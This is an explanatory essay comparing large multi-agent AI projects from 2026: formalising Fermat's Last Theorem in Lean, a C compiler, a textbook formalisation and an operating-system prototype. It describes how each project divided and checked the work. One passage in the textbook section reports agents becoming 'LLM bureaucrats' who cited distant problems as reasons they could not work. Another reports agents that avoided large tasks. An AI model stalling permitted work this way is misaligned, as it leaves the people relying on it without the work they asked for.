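Several projects in 2026 used anywhere from dozens to thirty thousand agents. None was a controlled experiment, but they are useful because the people who ran them had to decide where to divide a very large job, and most described what happened when they divided it badly.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995. Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, for instance in the programming language Lean. This is a huge job because written proofs skip steps that seem obvious and rely on earlier papers that mostly exist only in ordinary prose. A human-led project at Imperial College London, funded from 2024 to 2029, aims in that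 time only to reduce the theorem to results known by the late 1980s.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code.

Earlier attempts had failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated work. The effort succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab members had helped build. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

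Prove2Me divides work into cards. Each card holds one theorem statement, its proof once an agent has found one, and links to the smaller statements that the proof relies on. These links connect the cards into a graph with Fermat's theorem at the top. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones or search the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on.

Suppose theorem A follows from B and C. One agent can derive A from B and C while two others are still proving them, because it needs only their exact statements, not their proofs. By contrast, the person choosing the lease for the planned shop needed to know how the forecaster had arrived at the sales figure. Byrnes's complaint that abstractions leak therefore applies much less to mathematical proofs.

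Prove2Me also kept statements and proofs in separate files, which sped up compilation and let many agents work without editing the same file. Each statement had a plain-language description so that agents could search for results to reuse.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that an agent can waste days trying to prove a false statement or building on it. Other agents usually checked whether a card's statement was true before anyone worked on the card, and they caught several false ones early. On the ninth day they found one at about 10 am, and before 1 pm the team had corrected it and proved the whole branch it belonged to.

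The checkers were copies of the same model, and they made mistakes. On the last day, one approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one) because it had relied on an argument for one case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had built on the lemma. Copies can evidently catch some of one another's errors if they use different methods, at least where a calculation can settle the question.

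The agents had the same weights, but it mattered which of them took a card. On the tenth day, one agent took over a step that another had expected to take weeks, and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written earlier contained most of the hard part in another form. A copy that hadn't written that proof might have taken much longer.

People wrote only one line of mathematics, the statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". They also had to check the whole result, because Prove2Me had tested each proof only against the statements directly below it. The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform, built them into a single project, and ran two independent checking tools on it.

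### The same theorem with a thousand agents

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a repeat of the August run with one lead agent and 999 helpers. The agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They shared a database and used Git, a standard tool for merging many programmers' changes into one set of files. They finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as in August, using a third as many output tokens and producing a proof one-seventh as long.

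But this team had a head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones), the definitions they used, and 47 lemmas from the August proof, while the first team had started with one line. The November agents also ran a newer model, so nobody can tell how much of the extra speed came from having more agents.

iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes how the agents organised themselves. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five tables in the database for assigning tasks, publishing plans, sharing notes, tracking subtasks and recording finished work. It then put 16 or 17 agents on each statement.

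After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three statements. The lead set aside 47 others that the helpers considered too hard for the time available and moved almost everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the hard statements, the helpers increasingly created and claimed subtasks without waiting for the lead.

The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which Wiles's proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at less than 1%. Once almost everything else was done, the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They broke it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep, and proved it after 28.4 hours. Lean confirmed the final theorem 18 minutes later.

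The agents' forecasts had been just as poor in August. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of another major theorem, and they finished it that evening. A manager who fixed the stages and staffing in advance would have got both badly wrong. With a shared list, an agent that finishes early takes another piece of work.

Martin and colleagues had to prepare the computers as well as the prompt. When agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. In the final run, every agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access, and a classifier checked each command before it ran. The only reminders during the run were 19 automatic messages to the lead about how much time was left.

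Anthropic hasn't said what either run cost, but the token counts allow a rough estimate. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the August run's 6 billion output tokens would cost $240,000 and the November run's output would cost about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read.

### A compiler built from failing tests

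Early in 2026, sixteen agents running Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents had no orchestrator and no way to message each other. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. After finishing, the agent merged its changes and removed the file, and a new instance started with an empty context.

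Dividing the work among agents worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could fix a different failure. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which amounted to one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no better than one.

Carlini got the agents moving again with a new test. It compiled most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the result didn't run, the agents' compiler had mishandled something in that random selection, and the agent could narrow it down further. Each agent then had its own files and bugs to work on. This divided the search for faults, although the compiler itself was as interdependent as before. Some faults appeared only when two particular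 files were both compiled with the new compiler, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter checks on every change. The work cost just under $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines, can build Linux for three processor families, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it still needs GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, which the agents never managed to fix.

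### A textbook with job titles

A project at Meta came closest to an assembly line. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 30,000 instances of Claude Opus 4.5 translated a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, more than 500 pages long, into Lean in a week.

In the basic design, a "sketcher" translated a chapter's definitions and theorem statements, and a "prover" filled in each missing proof. Two reviewers then checked the result, one for the mathematics and one for code quality. A change entered the shared files only if both approved it and everything still compiled.

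Provers often ran into problems outside their own theorem, such as a missing lemma or a bad definition. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore added "maintainers", which took any kind of problem from a shared list and could change many files at once. Maintainers used 54% of all tokens and provers used 30%, and the researchers now wonder whether a separate prover role is necessary.

About 16,400 of the agents had jobs that involved proposing changes, and roughly a fifth of them got a change into the shared files. Almost 4,700 stopped because other unfinished work blocked them, and the system put their tasks back in the queue. Gloeckle and colleagues suggest using a graph of dependencies to decide which tasks to start first. The Fermat agents had such a graph in August.

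Agents also had to wait in a single queue to merge their changes. By the time a change reached the front, other changes had often made it out of date, and the agent had to revise it and queue again. Some agents gave up and reported the problem on the shared list, so the system started more maintainers, which made the queue longer.

The agents' worst trouble with the mathematics came from Bender–Knuth involutions, a way of rearranging tables of numbers that the book takes five pages to define and justify. The agents wrote a different definition for each of two parts of the book, and both were wrong. Lean can't detect such errors because it checks whether a proof follows from the definitions, not whether the definitions match the textbook. Provers proved the lemmas that were true under the wrong definitions. They left comments and counterexamples on the false ones, but none investigated the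 underlying problem.

Stricter rules didn't solve this. When the agents had to document carefully what was blocking them, some became what Gloeckle and colleagues call "LLM bureaucrats", who explained why a distant problem prevented them from working. With looser rules, the agents showed more initiative but duplicated code and mixed up conventions.

The researchers adjusted the prompts, roles and software during the run, and paused it a few times to have other agents report on the remaining work. They also spot-checked important statements and definitions. They estimate the cost at about $100,000, or $300 for each of the 340 target theorems and definitions. Output tokens account for only $14,000 of this, so the Fermat runs may have cost several times the amount calculated from my output figures.

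### An operating system in eight days

The prototype operating system Anthropic presented in November had a less exact goal. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), an engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build it from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents that wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The system starts on a laptop and has file storage, windows, a login screen, an installer, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network.

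Neither Mediasat nor Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* gives a cost or explains how Fable 5.2 divided the work. If a system starts and runs, its parts must fit together reasonably well, but this is only weak evidence that the system is reliable or secure.

### Specialists on a line or generalists with a list?

| Project | Agents | Typical piece of work | How an agent got it | Main check | Cost |
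|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August | Dozens | One theorem | From the graph | Lean | $240,000 for output alone (estimate) |
| Fermat, November | 1,000 | One statement or subtask | From the lead, later from the database | Lean | $80,000 for output alone (estimate) |
| C compiler | 16 | One failing test or bug | By claiming it in a shared folder | Test suites and GCC | Just under $20,000 |
| Textbook | About 30,000 over a week | One theorem or problem | According to its role | Lean and two reviewers | About $100,000 |
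| Operating system | More than 1,000 | Not stated | From Fable 5.2 | Subagents' tests and reviews | Not stated |

In the Fermat and compiler projects, most agents were interchangeable generalists. They divided the work by theorem or bug, and an agent usually handled its whole piece, from reading what it needed and choosing an approach to writing the code and dealing with errors, so the work was still integrated on a small scale. The textbook project had fixed roles, but these mostly separated writing from checking, and a prover still took an average of 50 turns to work through its assignment.

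Carlini gave a few agents special duties, such as removing duplicated code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. But these duties covered the whole program, so the agents weren't stages that every piece of work had to pass through.

One weakness of a shared list is that no agent has to take the hard pieces. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, found that agents without assigned roles kept to small, safe changes and avoided large tasks. Cursor then divided the agents into a planner, an executor, workers and a judge, and made the executor solely responsible for completing the plan. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments had a similar position. In the November Fermat run, the lead sent 750 helpers to the theorem that looked hopeless.

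### How much depended on exact checks?

Lean let thousands of agents build on one another's results without reading one another's reasoning. A compiler has a similar advantage, because a program it compiles either passes a test or fails it. Carlini concluded that the tests had to be nearly perfect, since the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. When the exact check was missing or too coarse, as with the textbook's definitions and the first attempt to compile Linux, more agents didn't help.

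The checks also covered only some of what a customer might want. In August, Lean tested whether each proof was correct, but nothing forced the agents to keep the whole collection tidy. Anthropic later asked Claude to assess the proof, and Claude reported that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files were exact copies of material elsewhere and that one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. Updating the proof to a newer version of Lean meant repairing 19% of the proof files individually. The compiler also passed its tests, but even at its best it produces less efficient code than GCC with all optimisation turned off.

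All these projects also had a good guide to the answer. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that three mathematicians had already written out, the textbook contained complete proofs, and GCC showed what a working compiler should do. The agents still had to invent many of the details, but the overall approach was already known to work. A team looking for a new drug or planning a lawsuit may find halfway through that it has divided the job around the wrong idea.

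### The projects nobody announces

Companies choose which projects to publish, and a company that spent $100,000 on agents and got nothing useful would have little reason to announce it. The published accounts of successful projects do include some earlier failures. Before the textbook project, Gloeckle and colleagues tried having one agent set out all the statements in a paper and supervise a prover for each, but this failed on anything longer than a simple paper or a book chapter. Carlini had given the same compiler task to earlier Opus 4 models, which could barely produce a working compiler.

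Anthropic also published a clear failure in which swarms of agents made games that were all bad. The agents had twelve hours, their own virtual machines, a forum and shared code, much like the teams that succeeded. But the parts of a game depend on one another in ways that change as the game grows, and no program can check whether the result is good.

None of these projects compared its team with a single agent on the same budget, so they can't show that a team used its tokens better than one agent would have. The teams did save a lot of time. One instance writing 100 tokens a second without stopping would need almost two years to write the 6 billion tokens of the August run.
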